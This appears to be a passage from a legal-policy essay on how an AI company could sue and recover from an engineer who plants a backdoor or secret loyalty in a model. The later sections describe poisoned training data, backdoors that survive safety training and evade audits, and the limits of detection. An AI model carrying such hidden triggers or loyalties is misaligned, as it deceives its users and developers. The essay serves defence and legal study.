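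An engineer who tampers with a model is less likely to have such a promise. Few employers would knowingly take on the debts of someone who had sabotaged her last company's product, and courts often refuse to enforce an advance promise to cover someone's deliberate wrongdoing. A promise made after the tampering is more likely to be valid. If a competitor is paying the engineer's lawyers and has agreed to pay any judgment, the old employer should ask when the competitor made that agreement, because a date before the tampering would suggest that the competitor was behind it.

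### Whether bankruptcy wipes out the debt

When someone in the United States files for bankruptcy, most creditors have to stop collecting. At the end of the case, the court normally cancels ("discharges") the debts that the person could not pay. Some debts survive, mainly ones that arise from dishonesty or deliberate harm. The company has to ask the bankruptcy court to exempt such a debt, usually within a few months of the filing, and prove that it qualifies.

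A debt for "willful and malicious" injury to someone's property generally survives bankruptcy. The debtor must have intended the injury or known that it was practically certain. Intending the act that caused it is not enough. An engineer who ruined a model out of spite fits this test well. One who installed a secret loyalty could say that she wanted the model to keep working perfectly and hoped the company would lose no money. The Restatement of Employment Law has almost the opposite effect, because it clearly covers self-dealing but may not cover damage done in anger.

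Debts for fraud by a fiduciary survive bankruptcy too, but bankruptcy judges tend to define "fiduciary" more narrowly than employment lawyers do. They usually look for something close to a formal trust, in which the debtor was already looking after particular property for someone else. A bankruptcy judge could therefore decide that an engineer was not a fiduciary for this purpose, even if a New York court had held that she owed strict loyalty and forfeited a year's pay.

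The company might do better to argue that she obtained her pay by fraud, which is a separate ground for a debt to survive bankruptcy. That argument would suit an infiltrator who lied on her application. It might also work against an engineer who gave a false answer about the model in September and drew her salary for another six months because of it. It is much weaker against an engineer who said nothing.

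If the company won forfeiture without proving a loss, the engineer can argue in bankruptcy that her debt does not come from an injury, so the exception to discharge for deliberate injury doesn't apply. A discharge normally covers a debt for breach of contract too, unless the breach was also a deliberate wrong of another kind. If an American court enforced the contract but refused the tort claim, as the Beijing court did in Tian's case, the engineer might be able to wipe out the whole debt.

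The company should therefore think about the engineer's possible bankruptcy before it wins. It can ask the judge or jury to decide specifically whether she intended to harm it, since a bankruptcy court will often accept a finding that another court made after a full hearing. If the company settles, it can insist that she admit in writing what she did and why. An engineer who expects to file for bankruptcy will resist that admission, and the company may have to accept a smaller payment to get it.

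## How fast employers and courts can act

The company may wait years to collect from the engineer. It first has to discover the tampering, stop her from doing more, get an emergency order if it needs one, and win its case. The company took a year to discover the hypothetical engineer's tampering. Cutting off her access could take minutes and an emergency order perhaps a week, but a contested case could easily take two or three years to reach a final judgment.

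### From tampering to discovery

How long employers take to discover misconduct varies widely. Wang and Jin report that ByteDance dismissed an intern in August 2024 for acts in June and July, whereas Binghamton's parks director stole for almost six years.

The payroll software company Rippling first suspected a spy because of events outside its own systems. Its rival Deel had tried to recruit members of its payroll team over WhatsApp, and a journalist had asked about internal messages on payments into Russia. According to The Irish Times' *Global human resources giant claims rival used Dublin office employee* (2025), Rippling says a security review then found that Keith O'Brien, a payroll compliance manager in Dublin, had searched for those messages. He had also made 4,213 requests to preview the company's chat channels, nearly all on his phone. The Currency's *Deel CEO Alex Bouaziz will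 not appear in an Irish court* (2026) adds that Rippling set a "honey pot trap" for him, meaning bait for a spy.

A post-training engineer who opens and edits training data does not stand out in the logs the way a payroll manager who reads thousands of messages outside his job does, because editing that data is her job. Bait might still expose her if she is still tampering with the model. The company could tell each of three suspects about a different planned test for backdoors, then see whether anybody changes the model to pass one of them. This is less likely to catch someone who finished tampering in April 2026 and has left the model alone since.

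### From discovery to cutting off access

The company can take its most urgent steps without going to court. It can revoke the engineer's passwords and security keys, collect her work laptop, suspend her, and normally dismiss her the same day. It can also take the altered model offline and restore an earlier copy.

The company should copy its logs and the altered files before it suspends an engineer, because she will then know that she is a suspect. It should also look for automatic jobs that will keep running after she leaves and for other accounts she can use. If it dismisses her in California, it should still pay her final wages on time.

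Cutting off an engineer's access does not disable a backdoor she has put in a model. If the company keeps selling access to the altered model, she can open an ordinary customer account and type the trigger phrase, or give the phrase to somebody else.

Some departing employees try to prolong their access. Apple alleges in its suit against OpenAI that Tang Tan advised people OpenAI had recruited to stay at Apple as long as possible (Deutscher 2026, *Apple sues OpenAI, former employees over alleged intellectual property theft*). An AI company could reduce that risk by ending an engineer's right to change models on the day she gives notice, even if she works for another month.

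A court is useful for things the company does not control. The company generally cannot search the engineer's own phone, read her private email, or stop her from telling others about the backdoor. Employers in theft cases often need a court within days because a thief usually keeps what he took on personal devices or accounts. In tampering cases, however, most of the evidence and all of the damage may be on the company's own computers.

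### From filing to an emergency order

American courts can issue two kinds of order early in a case. A temporary restraining order lasts for days or weeks, until the judge can hold a proper hearing. A preliminary injunction follows that hearing and can last until the case ends.

The test for a preliminary injunction comes from the US Supreme Court's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc* (2008), and federal judges generally apply it to restraining orders too. The company has to show that:

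- it is likely to win the case;
- it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, meaning harm that money could not later put right;
- the balance of hardship between the two sides favours an order;
- the order is in the public interest.

In *Winter*, environmental groups wanted to restrict the Navy's use of sonar in training off southern California to protect whales. The lower courts had asked only whether irreparable harm was possible. Roberts, writing for the majority, held that it must be likely. He also held that the Navy should win even if harm was likely, because the public interest in trained crews outweighed the harm. Ginsburg, dissenting, would have let a judge accept a lower likelihood of harm if the plaintiff had a very strong claim.

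Irreparable harm is the difficult part for an AI company to prove. Once it has locked the engineer out and withdrawn the model, the damage is in the past, and a court can compensate the company with money. The company needs evidence that she is still likely to do more harm, such as by wiping her phone, selling the trigger phrase, or using the backdoor in copies of the model that customers run themselves. Her past tampering alone seems to show only the mere possibility of harm that Roberts rejected as insufficient.

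The other parts of the test depend on what the company asks for. An order not to destroy messages or reveal a trigger barely burdens an honest engineer, and the public has an interest in keeping criminals from using a backdoor, but an order that bars her from working on AI could end her career. If she says she acted because the model was dangerous, the order should leave her free to talk to the authorities.

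#### Orders without warning the engineer

Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows a judge to issue a restraining order before the engineer knows about the case (reproduced in Elias, Muller, Rantanen and colleagues, 2026, *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*). To get such an order, the company must swear to specific facts showing that it will suffer immediate and irreparable harm before she can respond. Its lawyer must also describe any attempt to notify her and explain why the court should not require notice.

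Such an order lasts at most 14 days, but the judge can extend it for a similar period for good cause, or for longer if the engineer agrees. The engineer can ask the judge to cancel it on two days' notice to the company, or less if the judge allows. The company must normally put up money to cover the engineer's losses in case the order turns out to be wrong.

The court order binds the engineer and anyone who knows about it and is actively working with her. If a rival was paying her for the backdoor, the company could therefore send the rival a copy of the order and hold it to the same terms before proving the payments.

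A company that sues its own engineer for disloyalty and breach of contract, with no federal claim, will often have to do so in state court, because both sides are usually citizens of the same state. State courts also issue emergency orders, under their own rules.

#### xAI's order against Xuechen Li

xAI got a restraining order five days after it sued Xuechen Li, one of its early engineers. Li had joined in February 2024, and PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT beating technology* dates the proceeds of his first share sale, $4.7 million, to 23 July 2025. xAI alleges that he copied its secrets and resigned soon afterwards. It sued on 28 August, and the first claim in xAI's *Complaint* (2025) was for breach of his confidentiality and invention agreement.

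The company had unusually good evidence. It said Li had admitted the theft in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, before it went to court, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports that Li's lawyer conceded at the 2 September hearing that the judge would issue an order. If an engineer denied everything, the hearing would be slower and its result less certain.

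Judge Rita Lin signed the order the same day. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) set these deadlines:

| Li had to | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Give up his devices and online accounts for up to 14 days, with the passwords | Three business days |
| List every place where he had kept xAI's confidential information | Three business days |
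| Answer written questions under oath and hand over documents | Seven days |
| Answer questions in person under oath | Ten days |
| Appear at a hearing on a longer order | 7 October 2025 |

Getting this much from an opponent can take months in an ordinary lawsuit. Lin also barred Li from destroying evidence. Li could not work on generative AI at OpenAI or another competitor, or discuss the subject with their staff, until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its information. The order lasted five weeks instead of the usual 14 days, partly because both sides agreed to it.

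An AI company could ask for nearly the same order against an engineer who tampers with a model. Her sworn answers might be the most useful part, because the company can't learn from its own logs who paid her or what she told them. The work ban suits tampering less well. The ban on Li would end once xAI's files were deleted, but an engineer who took nothing has no files to delete, so a judge would have to choose some other point for her ban to end.

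The order also left open whether Li could refuse to obey parts of it under the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects people from having to incriminate themselves. Li faced a criminal investigation, and Lin gave him one day to say which parts he refused to obey on that ground. The bans did not seem to her to raise the problem, but she thought the requirements to hand over devices and answer questions might. She asked both sides for written arguments by 8 September.

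An engineer who tampered with a model could also refuse to answer questions on the ground that her answers might incriminate her, since tampering may well be a crime. If she knows the trigger phrase and the company doesn't, her silence could delay the company by weeks. In a federal civil case, the jury may generally treat her silence as evidence against her. This helps the company win, but the company still won't know what is wrong with the model.

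#### Rippling's order against Keith O'Brien

Rippling acted even faster but still lost important evidence. On 12 March 2025, Mr Justice Sanfey of the Irish High Court heard the company without O'Brien present and ordered O'Brien not to use or disclose its confidential information and to hand over his devices. Two days later, a court-appointed solicitor went to the Dublin office to collect them. Rippling's lawyers told the judge that O'Brien kept his phone, locked himself in a bathroom for a time and then left. When warned about the consequences, he said he was willing to "take the risk". The solicitor did collect his laptop.

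On 16 March, O'Brien destroyed the phone with an axe. He later swore that a lawyer at Deel had directed him to do it, according to The Irish Times' *Former Irish Rippling employee says he passed information to rival firm* (2025). *I had a breakdown* (2025), from the same newspaper, reports that he admitted in court that the phone was gone and said he had been "under complete duress". Deel has called the allegations against it baseless.

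O'Brien then signed a cooperation agreement with Rippling on 27 March and admitted in a sworn statement that he had spied for Deel in return for thousands of euros a month. He said Deel's chief executive had suggested the arrangement. He had faced possible jail for contempt of court, but on 10 April Sanfey decided not to punish him. The Irish Times' *Rippling spy who destroyed phone with axe avoids court sanction* (2025) reports that the judge said O'Brien had "blatantly" broken the orders and damaged the case, but gave him credit for cooperating since.

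The order came within a day, but it depended on O'Brien obeying it, and for two weeks he didn't. Most of the suspicious activity had been on the phone he destroyed. His cooperation probably replaced some of the lost evidence, but a confession from someone who admits lying to his employer is weaker evidence than his messages would have been. A company that wants an engineer's phone should have someone ready to collect it when the engineer first hears about the order, and should expect that the engineer may refuse to hand it over.

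Settling quickly with O'Brien also made it harder for Rippling to add defendants to the Irish case. It later added three Deel executives, who objected. Kildare Nationalist's *Three executives removed from High Court case over alleged trade secrets* (2026) reports that Sanfey removed them because, by the time Rippling added them, it had no dispute left with O'Brien for them to be part of. He gave three rulings in the case that day, and Sanfey (2026), in *People Centre, INC [D/B/A Rippling] and Anor -v- O'Brien and Ors*, dates the third to 20 March 2026. The case against Deel itself continued. American rules on adding defendants differ, but a company that plans to settle with its engineer and pursue whoever paid her should check which to do first.

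#### Seizing property under trade-secret law

Federal law has a stronger measure for someone who would ignore an order. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, set out in the US Code's *§ 1836. Civil proceedings*, a judge can send federal officers to seize property without warning its owner. The power exists only for "extraordinary circumstances". Among other things, the company has to show that:

- an ordinary order would fail because the person would evade it;
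- the person would destroy, move or hide the property if warned;
- the company is likely to prove that the person took a trade secret by improper means, or conspired to;
- the person actually has both the secret and the property to be seized.

The company cannot take part in the seizure. The court keeps what the officers take and keeps any device that stores data offline. It must hold a hearing within seven days unless the people affected agree to another date. At that hearing, the company has to prove its case again. If the seizure was wrongful or excessive, the company can owe damages.

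An employee like O'Brien in the United States would be a natural target. But Rippling might have struggled to prove that he would defy a judge before he locked himself in the bathroom, and two days after that the phone was in pieces.

If an engineer tampers with a model but takes no trade secret, a court almost certainly cannot order a seizure. The statute allows seizure only of property "necessary to prevent the propagation or dissemination of the trade secret". An engineer who altered the weights on the company's servers and took nothing has no secret to spread, so seizing her laptop would not help prevent that. Even if a court accepted the doubtful argument that she "used" the company's secrets when she tampered, it could not order a seizure, because the statute separately requires her to possess the secret.

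A company could argue that the trigger phrase is itself a trade secret held by the engineer, but a judge would probably find the argument too strained to justify such a drastic power. She devised the phrase at work, so her invention agreement may give the company the rights to it, and it is valuable only while few people know it. But a trade secret's owner has to take reasonable steps to keep it secret, and the company would find it hard to claim it had done so for a phrase it has never seen.

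The company could meet the possession requirement if the engineer took home a copy of the original weights to practise on, or of the poisoned examples mixed with real training data. It would still have to show why an ordinary order was not enough.

The company may be more worried that she will spend her money. Elias and colleagues also reproduce Rule 64, which lets a federal court use the seizure remedies of the state where it sits to secure a future judgment. One of these is attachment, in which the court holds a defendant's property before the case is decided. State law determines when attachment is available, and it is often hard to get against an individual. It matters most for publicly traded shares, which she could sell in an afternoon.

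### How arbitration changes the timetable

Many employment contracts require disputes to go to a private arbitrator. This can slow the employer down at the start of a case, because the parties may first have to appoint one. The larger arbitration organisations offer emergency arbitrators within a day or so, but they usually expect both sides to take part, which warns the engineer. An arbitrator also cannot send officers to enforce an order or jail someone who disobeys it.

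Employers usually go to court for the emergency order and to an arbitrator for the rest of the case. Courts in California and New York can generally grant temporary orders to protect a case that belongs in arbitration, particularly if the arbitrator's decision might otherwise come too late to matter. The contract should expressly allow this. Without such a clause, the engineer's lawyer can spend the first week arguing about who has the power to decide, and the engineer could erase evidence from her phones in that time.

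Arbitration may resolve a dispute faster than a lawsuit, because an arbitrator can often hold a hearing sooner than a busy court and the loser has few grounds for appeal. But a court must confirm the award before the company can enforce it like a court judgment. Google, for example, had to ask a San Francisco court to confirm its award against Anthony Levandowski.

An arbitration clause normally covers only the people who agreed to it. If a competitor bribed the engineer, the company may therefore have to arbitrate against her and sue the competitor separately. In *Guild Mortgage*, which was roughly similar, the lender arbitrated against its branch manager and sued the rival lender separately. That suit was still at an early stage in 2026.

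### From filing to a final judgment

The table compares the dates in six disputes involving employees, former employees or interns. Only the ByteDance dispute is about tampering with a model.

| Case | Conduct, alleged or admitted | Case began | First important ruling | Result or latest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI v. Li | Late July 2025 | 28 August 2025 | Restraining order, 2 September 2025 | Hearing on a longer order set for 7 October 2025 |
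| Rippling v. O'Brien and Deel (Ireland) | From about October 2024 | 12 March 2025 | Emergency order, 12 March 2025 | Claim against O'Brien dropped in August 2025; case against Deel continuing in March 2026 |
| Binghamton v. Whalen | January 2007 to November 2012 | After his guilty plea in April 2014 | Liability, June 2015 | $316,535.54 on appeal, 2 June 2016 |
| ByteDance v. Tian (China) | June and July 2024 | Accepted by the court on 25 November 2024 | Award of 500,000 yuan | Appeal pending in October 2026 |
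| Google v. Levandowski | Before and after he left Google | In arbitration | Arbitration award | Award confirmed in March 2020 |
| Apple v. Liu, Tan and OpenAI | Early 2026, for Liu's downloads | 10 July 2026 | Hearing on an early order, 14 October 2026 | Trial due in July 2027 |

xAI and Rippling had their first orders within five days. Apple's case was three months old before its hearing in October 2026. An emergency order seems to come quickly when the employer asks for one at the start and has strong evidence, and xAI and Rippling did both.

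Final results take far longer. FindLaw's copy of the *Whalen* opinion shows that the city won its money more than two years after the guilty plea, even though the plea should have made the case quick. The trial judge ruled on liability in June 2015, but the city then had to appeal to get the money. ByteDance's dispute was nearly two years old in October 2026 and still on appeal.

A case can also end early because the employer loses. Lin first dismissed xAI's separate suit against OpenAI in February 2026 and issued the final dismissal four months later, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

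If the company sues the hypothetical engineer in April 2027 and the case moves at the pace planned for Apple's, the trial would start around April 2028, two years after she finished tampering. An appeal could add another year or more. By then the company would probably have replaced the model several times. The judgment could still make her forfeit pay and compensate the company, but it would come too late to protect the model's users.

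### When it is too late to sue

Every claim has a limitation period, a deadline for starting the lawsuit. How long an employer has to sue over hidden tampering depends on whether that period starts when the engineer tampers with the model or when the tampering is discovered.

The period for suing over a written contract generally runs from the breach and lasts four years in California and six in New York. New York courts normally apply this rule even if the employer doesn't know about the breach, while California courts sometimes start the period later if the breach was secret. For fraud, California allows three years from discovery, and New York allows six years from the fraud or two from its discovery, whichever is longer.

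Under the federal trade-secrets statute, a company has three years to sue after it discovers the misuse or should have discovered it with reasonable care. The statute treats continuing misuse as a single claim, so a new three-year period would not begin each time the engineer used the same secret again.

The hypothetical company found the tampering after one year, well within all these periods. Suppose instead that it found nothing until 1 June 2033.

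| Claim | Ordinary deadline |
|---|---|
| Breach of contract, California | March and April 2030, unless the court delays the start |
| Breach of contract, New York | March and April 2032 |
| Fraud, New York | June 2035 |
| Fraud, California | June 2036 |
| Federal trade-secrets claim, if tampering qualifies | June 2036 |

The deadline for suing over disloyalty is less predictable. In New York it is three or six years, depending on the remedy and on whether fraud is central to the claim. The Second Circuit decided in *Carco* that a faithless-servant claim is a contract claim, which may help an employer argue for six years. California courts usually allow three or four years, and can start counting later if the employee was a fiduciary who hid the facts.

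These deadlines could also limit how much pay a company recovers. In *Whalen*, the city sued after April 2014 and recovered pay dating back to January 2007, more than seven years earlier. The opinion does not mention a time limit, but defendants normally have to raise that defence themselves. The case is therefore poor evidence that a company could recover pay from that long ago if the engineer raised the defence.

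#### How concealment extends the time

Courts are reluctant to let someone benefit from a delay she caused. If the engineer lied to keep the company from suing, a judge can pause the time limit for bringing the claim or refuse to let her rely on it. A false answer to the testing team in September 2026 would be good evidence for doing so, but only if the lie is why the company found nothing.

An engineer's silence alone usually does not extend the company's deadline to sue unless she had a duty to speak. The deadline may therefore depend on whether she was a fiduciary or had a contract that required her to report tampering. If she had such a contract, the company could also argue that each month of silence was a new breach with its own deadline, though a court might not agree.

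If the time limit for suing runs from when the company should have discovered the sabotage, it can start before the company knows about it. Suppose a tester reports in 2028 that the model behaves strangely when it sees a certain phrase, and nobody investigates. The engineer will argue that the three years began then. A judge should not treat every odd result as notice of sabotage, but the company's best answer would be a written record of what it checked and why it found an innocent explanation.

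An AI company also needs to keep evidence for as long as it can sue. Companies often delete detailed logs after a year or two to save storage. A company that does this could discover a backdoor in 2033, have until 2036 to sue for fraud, and no longer be able to show who changed the data. Keeping every intermediate file would be expensive, but it would cost much less to keep a record of who changed which dataset and a fingerprint of each version.

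Once the company finds the tampering, it may not have years to sue. A judge who pauses the limitation period because of concealment may expect the company to sue within a reasonable time of learning the truth. If it would rather investigate or negotiate first, it can ask the engineer to sign an agreement that pauses the limitation period. She has some reason to accept, because the company may otherwise file a public lawsuit that week.

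## Whether a civil remedy can repair a tampered model

A company that sues its engineer in time and wins everything it asks for may still own a model with a backdoor in it. Undoing the harm could mean taking away the engineer's gain, compensating the company for its loss, or restoring the model to what it would have been without the tampering. A money judgment can do the first two. Restoring the model requires engineering work and often information that only the engineer has.

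Forfeiture and disgorgement take away the engineer's gain. If the hypothetical engineer gives up $1.6 million in pay and a $200,000 bribe, the company receives the money, but the backdoor still responds to its trigger. Compensatory damages address the company's loss and can cover the cost of retraining. But the company also has to know which training run to repeat and have clean data to repeat it with, which damages don't provide. It also can't wait for the damages before repairing the model, because a final judgment may be years away and people are using the model now.

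### Orders to disclose, hand over and cooperate

The company most needs information from the engineer. It can ask a court to make her say under oath which files she changed and when, what the trigger is, and whom the model serves. It can also ask for any code she used, the examples she added, and any copy of the model she kept at home.

Precise answers are far more useful than a general confession. If the company knows the trigger phrase, it can test it on the model before and after the repair to see whether the response has changed. It also helps to know whom the engineer was working for. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that a loyalty to a specific person or body gives defenders a starting point, since they know whose interests to test for. A rough description may not be enough, though. In the study *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*,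 auditors who questioned the models directly never uncovered the loyalty, even when they knew its broad structure. The company's lawyers should therefore press for file names, dates and exact wording.

An order to cooperate is harder to get, and courts prefer to keep it narrow. The US District Court for the Northern District of California ordered Xuechen Li to work with xAI to reset any password he claimed to have forgotten. That task is small and easy to verify, while an order to help the company's engineers until the model is safe has no clear end point.

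The company may also need an order against anything the engineer left running. Faegre Drinker's *Defendants' AI Agent's Actions Expose Them to Sanctions* (2026) describes *Capconvert v. Brown*, in which a court had barred a former employee and his new company from using his old employer's information, or AI tools built with it. They kept operating AI agents that drew on that information or still had access to it. In July 2026, a federal magistrate judge found that this violated the order and rejected the former employee's attempt to distinguish his own active conduct from what the agents did. An engineer whose automated job keeps adding bad examples to a dataset after such an order probably couldn't defend herself by saying she hadn't touched the job since.

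### The privilege against self-incrimination

An engineer who fears prosecution can rely on the Fifth Amendment in a civil case too. In the most detailed example, Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, sued Uber over files that Anthony Levandowski had allegedly taken, and demanded documents from him although he was not a defendant.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Regarding Waymo Subpoena to Levandowski* (2017) refused to make Levandowski produce the documents Waymo had subpoenaed. Magistrate Judge Corley reasoned that a person who hands over a document admits that it exists, that he has it and that it is genuine. Levandowski also did not have to give Waymo a list of what he was withholding, because the list could lead prosecutors to evidence. Waymo argued that its right to recover its stolen property should override his privilege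 against self-incrimination. Corley called that argument "specious", since by the same logic the government's interest in convicting criminals would override the privilege too.

An exception applies where the government already knows that the documents exist and are genuine, and that the person has them. Corley doubted that a private company could use the exception, and found no evidence of such knowledge anyway.

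An engineer with poisoned examples on her home computer could make the same argument as Levandowski. Her argument would be even stronger if she were asked about the trigger phrase, because answering would amount to a confession. The privilege requires only a reasonable fear of prosecution, and the company does not fully control whether she has one. In Waymo's case, the trial judge referred the matter to federal prosecutors.

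#### What the privilege leaves open

The Fifth Amendment privilege protects the engineer's own testimony and documents, but not evidence that other people hold. Axios' *Appeals court rejects Uber exec's broad Fifth Amendment argument* (2017) reports that Levandowski could not use it to have Uber redact its documents, so Waymo could seek a report that outside investigators had prepared before Uber bought his start-up. An AI company is in a better position than Waymo was, because the altered data and the logs should be on its own machines. If a rival paid the engineer, the company can demand the rival's copies of its messages with the engineer.

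The privilege therefore does most damage where the only record is in the engineer's head. A trigger phrase may be exactly that.

Judges look for ways to keep the case moving. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a law firm's commentary, reports that Li objected to parts of the order against him. He said the FBI had searched his home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued and taken three phones and several computers. He argued that listing where xAI's data was would answer the prosecutors' questions for them. On 9 September 2025, Judge Lin ruled that he had to appear for questioning but could claim the privilege against self-incrimination question by question. She also let xAI start demanding evidence from third parties immediately. Nine months later, xAI's suit against Li was still pending, according to Exame's *Musk sofre derrota na Justiça em ação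 da xAI contra OpenAI* (2026).

In a California state court, unlike a federal one, the company cannot ask the jury to hold an engineer's silence against her.

The employer has some leverage of its own. The Fifth Amendment restrains the government, so a private company can generally dismiss an engineer who refuses to explain a change. Uber fired Levandowski in May 2017 when he would not cooperate with its internal investigation. Courthouse News reports that Judge Alsup had ordered Uber to make Levandowski return the files, and that Alsup later refused to take back "one word" of that order. But the dismissal did not get Waymo the documents, which Levandowski was still withholding when Corley ruled in July. Once a company has fired someone, it can no longer use the threat of dismissal to make them talk. If its share plan lets it pause vesting, it may learn more by suspending the engineer and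 leaving her $2.4 million of unvested shares undecided while she considers whether to talk.

Only the government can remove the obstacle completely. Prosecutors can ask a court to grant the engineer immunity, after which she has to answer and they cannot use her answers against her. Whether they would ask probably depends on how dangerous the model is. The trigger phrase might well be worth more to the public than a conviction if the backdoor is in software that hospitals or the military rely on. It's hard to see why a prosecutor would bother if a coding model has only become slightly worse.

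### Personal service, contempt and false answers

Even if the engineer has no fear of prosecution, perhaps because she has already served her sentence, the company can't get a court order making her come back and fix the model. American courts almost never force anyone to perform personal services, and section 3390 of the California Civil Code expressly prohibits it. Forced labour is objectionable in itself, and a judge has no good way to tell whether someone is debugging as well as she can. The company might not want her to do the repair herself anyway, since that would give a proven saboteur access to the weights again.

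The engineer can agree to help, as Keith O'Brien did when he settled with Rippling. A settlement can be more useful than a court order because it can tie money to results. The company might drop part of its claim when the trigger phrase she gives works, and more of it when the retrained model passes its tests. It should also be able to revive the whole claim if it finds a second change she did not mention.

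If she disobeys an order, a judge can hold her in contempt and fine her for each day she refuses, or jail her until she complies, though federal law caps the jailing of a witness who won't testify at eighteen months. These measures work only on someone who is able to comply. A judge cannot lawfully keep her in jail to make her reveal a phrase she has forgotten, and it is hard for anyone else to tell whether she has forgotten it or is refusing to reveal it.

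A false answer may be worse for the company than silence. Suppose the engineer planted two backdoors and admits to one. The company tests the phrase she gives, finds that it works, removes the behaviour and releases the model with the other backdoor still in place. It has no comparable test for a backdoor she leaves out. Her answer would be perjury, but she could be punished for it only if someone discovered the lie.

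Even an honest engineer may not know everything the change affected. She knows which examples she wrote, but a model can learn more from them than she intended. She also may not know which later projects reused her dataset, especially if she has since moved to another team.

### Prompts and weights

How much the company needs from the engineer who tampered with its model depends on where she made the change. A change to the system prompt, the plain-text instructions a company gives its model before each conversation, is easy to reverse. In February 2025, xAI blamed an employee for a line that told its chatbot Grok to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and it removed the line. In May 2025, after Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, xAI said that someone had changed the prompt without authorisation. It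 promised to publish its prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review.

In both cases the company could read the offending instruction and restore the earlier text without help from the employee or a court. The weights had not changed, so the model did not need retraining.

Trained behaviour is different because changing a model's prompt leaves its weights as they were. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4 looked up Musk's views before answering some political questions. xAI called this unintended and said that the model was reasoning from its knowledge of who had made it. The company adjusted the prompt to discourage the behaviour, which is a common and sensible fix. Nobody has shown that an engineer caused the behaviour on purpose. If an engineer had done so, the disposition would still be in the model, and the company would be relying on the prompt to restrain it.

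Banerjee and Aarne explain that security tools can flag an altered line of code, but the effect of poisoned data becomes part of what the model has learned and leaves no obvious mark.

| Where the engineer made the change | What restores the model | What remains in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The earlier text | Very little |
| Finished model file, replaced with an altered copy | The original file | Whether the original was clean |
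| Post-training data | An earlier copy, with post-training repeated on clean data | Whether the company has found all the bad data |
| Pre-training data | A new model, trained from the beginning | The same, across far more data |
| Data for a model whose answers trained a later one | New training for both models | Which answers carried the fault |

### Returning to a clean version

Developers save copies of a model throughout training, so the company will usually have one from before the tampering, but it has to choose the right one. The hypothetical engineer began tampering on 1 March 2026. If the company can prove only an edit on 20 March and goes back to a copy from 15 March, that copy may contain two weeks of her tampering. The date she began also decides how much pay she forfeits.

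Banerjee and Aarne recommend that companies sign their saved copies of models with checksums, short codes calculated from a file that change if anyone alters it. Checksums are an excellent defence against someone who swaps the finished model for another. But they only show that a file hasn't changed since the company signed it, so a model trained on poisoned data would still receive a valid signature.

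If the company goes back to the last clean copy, it also loses any improvements it has made since. In March 2027 that copy is a year old, and customers will not want it. The company would start from that copy and repeat the later training without the altered data.

The company then has to decide which data to leave out. Banerjee and Aarne cite research in which an AI system failed to remove the poisoned examples from training data even after the researchers had told it exactly how they had poisoned the data. The company therefore can't rely on inspecting the engineer's work and deleting what looks wrong. It is safer to discard everything she worked on, which could be a lot after two years in the job. A truthful list of what she altered would save the company substantial money. If she worked on forty datasets and can show that she altered two, the company may be able to keep some of the other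 thirty-eight, although it would be trusting someone who had already deceived it.

### What research has found about detection and removal

Finding the hidden behaviour in the existing model and removing it would be much cheaper, but *Sleeper Agents* showed in 2024 that a backdoor could survive standard safety training. More recent work gives little reason to count on better results.

The fullest evidence comes from TrojAI, a programme run from 2020 by the US intelligence community's research agency. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two kinds of detection. One looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models that can be compared with others, but in large models the traces are too faint to stand out. The other works backwards to find the trigger. It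 needs far more computing power, but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's contests, even as the models grew. Methods that worked for image recognition did not transfer easily to language.

Reese and colleagues describe finding backdoors in large language models as an unsolved problem, because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger need not be a fixed phrase. They also say that nobody can yet reliably remove a backdoor without damaging the model's ordinary performance. The methods the programme tried can reduce the threat, but defenders "cannot be certain that the model is completely clean" afterwards.

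Banerjee and Aarne make a similar point about political slant, which is the easiest kind of subversion to detect. Developers can suppress the obvious signs with further training, but subtle patterns often persist, and a slant is difficult to trace to particular examples among trillions of words and word fragments.

These findings make the employer's position look somewhat worse than it is, because TrojAI concentrated on organisations that receive a finished model and have little or no access to its training data. An AI company that trained the model itself has the data, the earlier copies and the records of who changed what. It can therefore rebuild the model, which a customer cannot do, though this advantage depends on the quality of those records.

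TrojAI also found that models often develop weaknesses resembling backdoors without anyone planting them, because they learn false shortcuts from their data, such as an association between cows and grass. Reese and colleagues say that this blurs the line between a flawed model and an attacked one. The distinction hardly matters for the repair, since the company wants both kinds of weakness gone, but it matters a great deal in court, where the engineer's lawyer could argue that nobody planted the weakness. A company that finds a strange response to an unusual phrase should therefore look for an altered file before it accuses anyone.

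### Copies and successors

By March 2027 the altered model has been in use for months, and the company may have used it to build others. Developers often train a new model partly on an older one's answers, or have the older one grade the new one's work. If the model was altered to favour a rival, its grades could have favoured that rival too. The company has to list every model trained on the altered model's answers or grades and decide which to rebuild.

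Beck Reed Riden conclude that a company may be unable to prove that stolen material shaped a rival's model without deep access to the rival's systems. The employer here has that access to its own systems, but the commentary quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, admitting in 2025 that developers do not understand how their own models work. The employer can use its records to establish that a successor was trained on two million of the altered model's answers, but not what the successor learned from them. The cautious choice is therefore to train the successor again without those answers, which might cost more than everything else in the lawsuit.

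The model's other products are even more scattered. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding model that secretly writes exploitable code, undetected for nine months. Government and industry then have to rewrite years of software because nobody can separate the safe code from the rest. Their example involves a foreign intelligence service and nearly universal use of one model, so an ordinary case would be much smaller. But every customer that had accepted the model's code would have to do the same kind of work, and the engineer would do none of it, whatever a court ordered.

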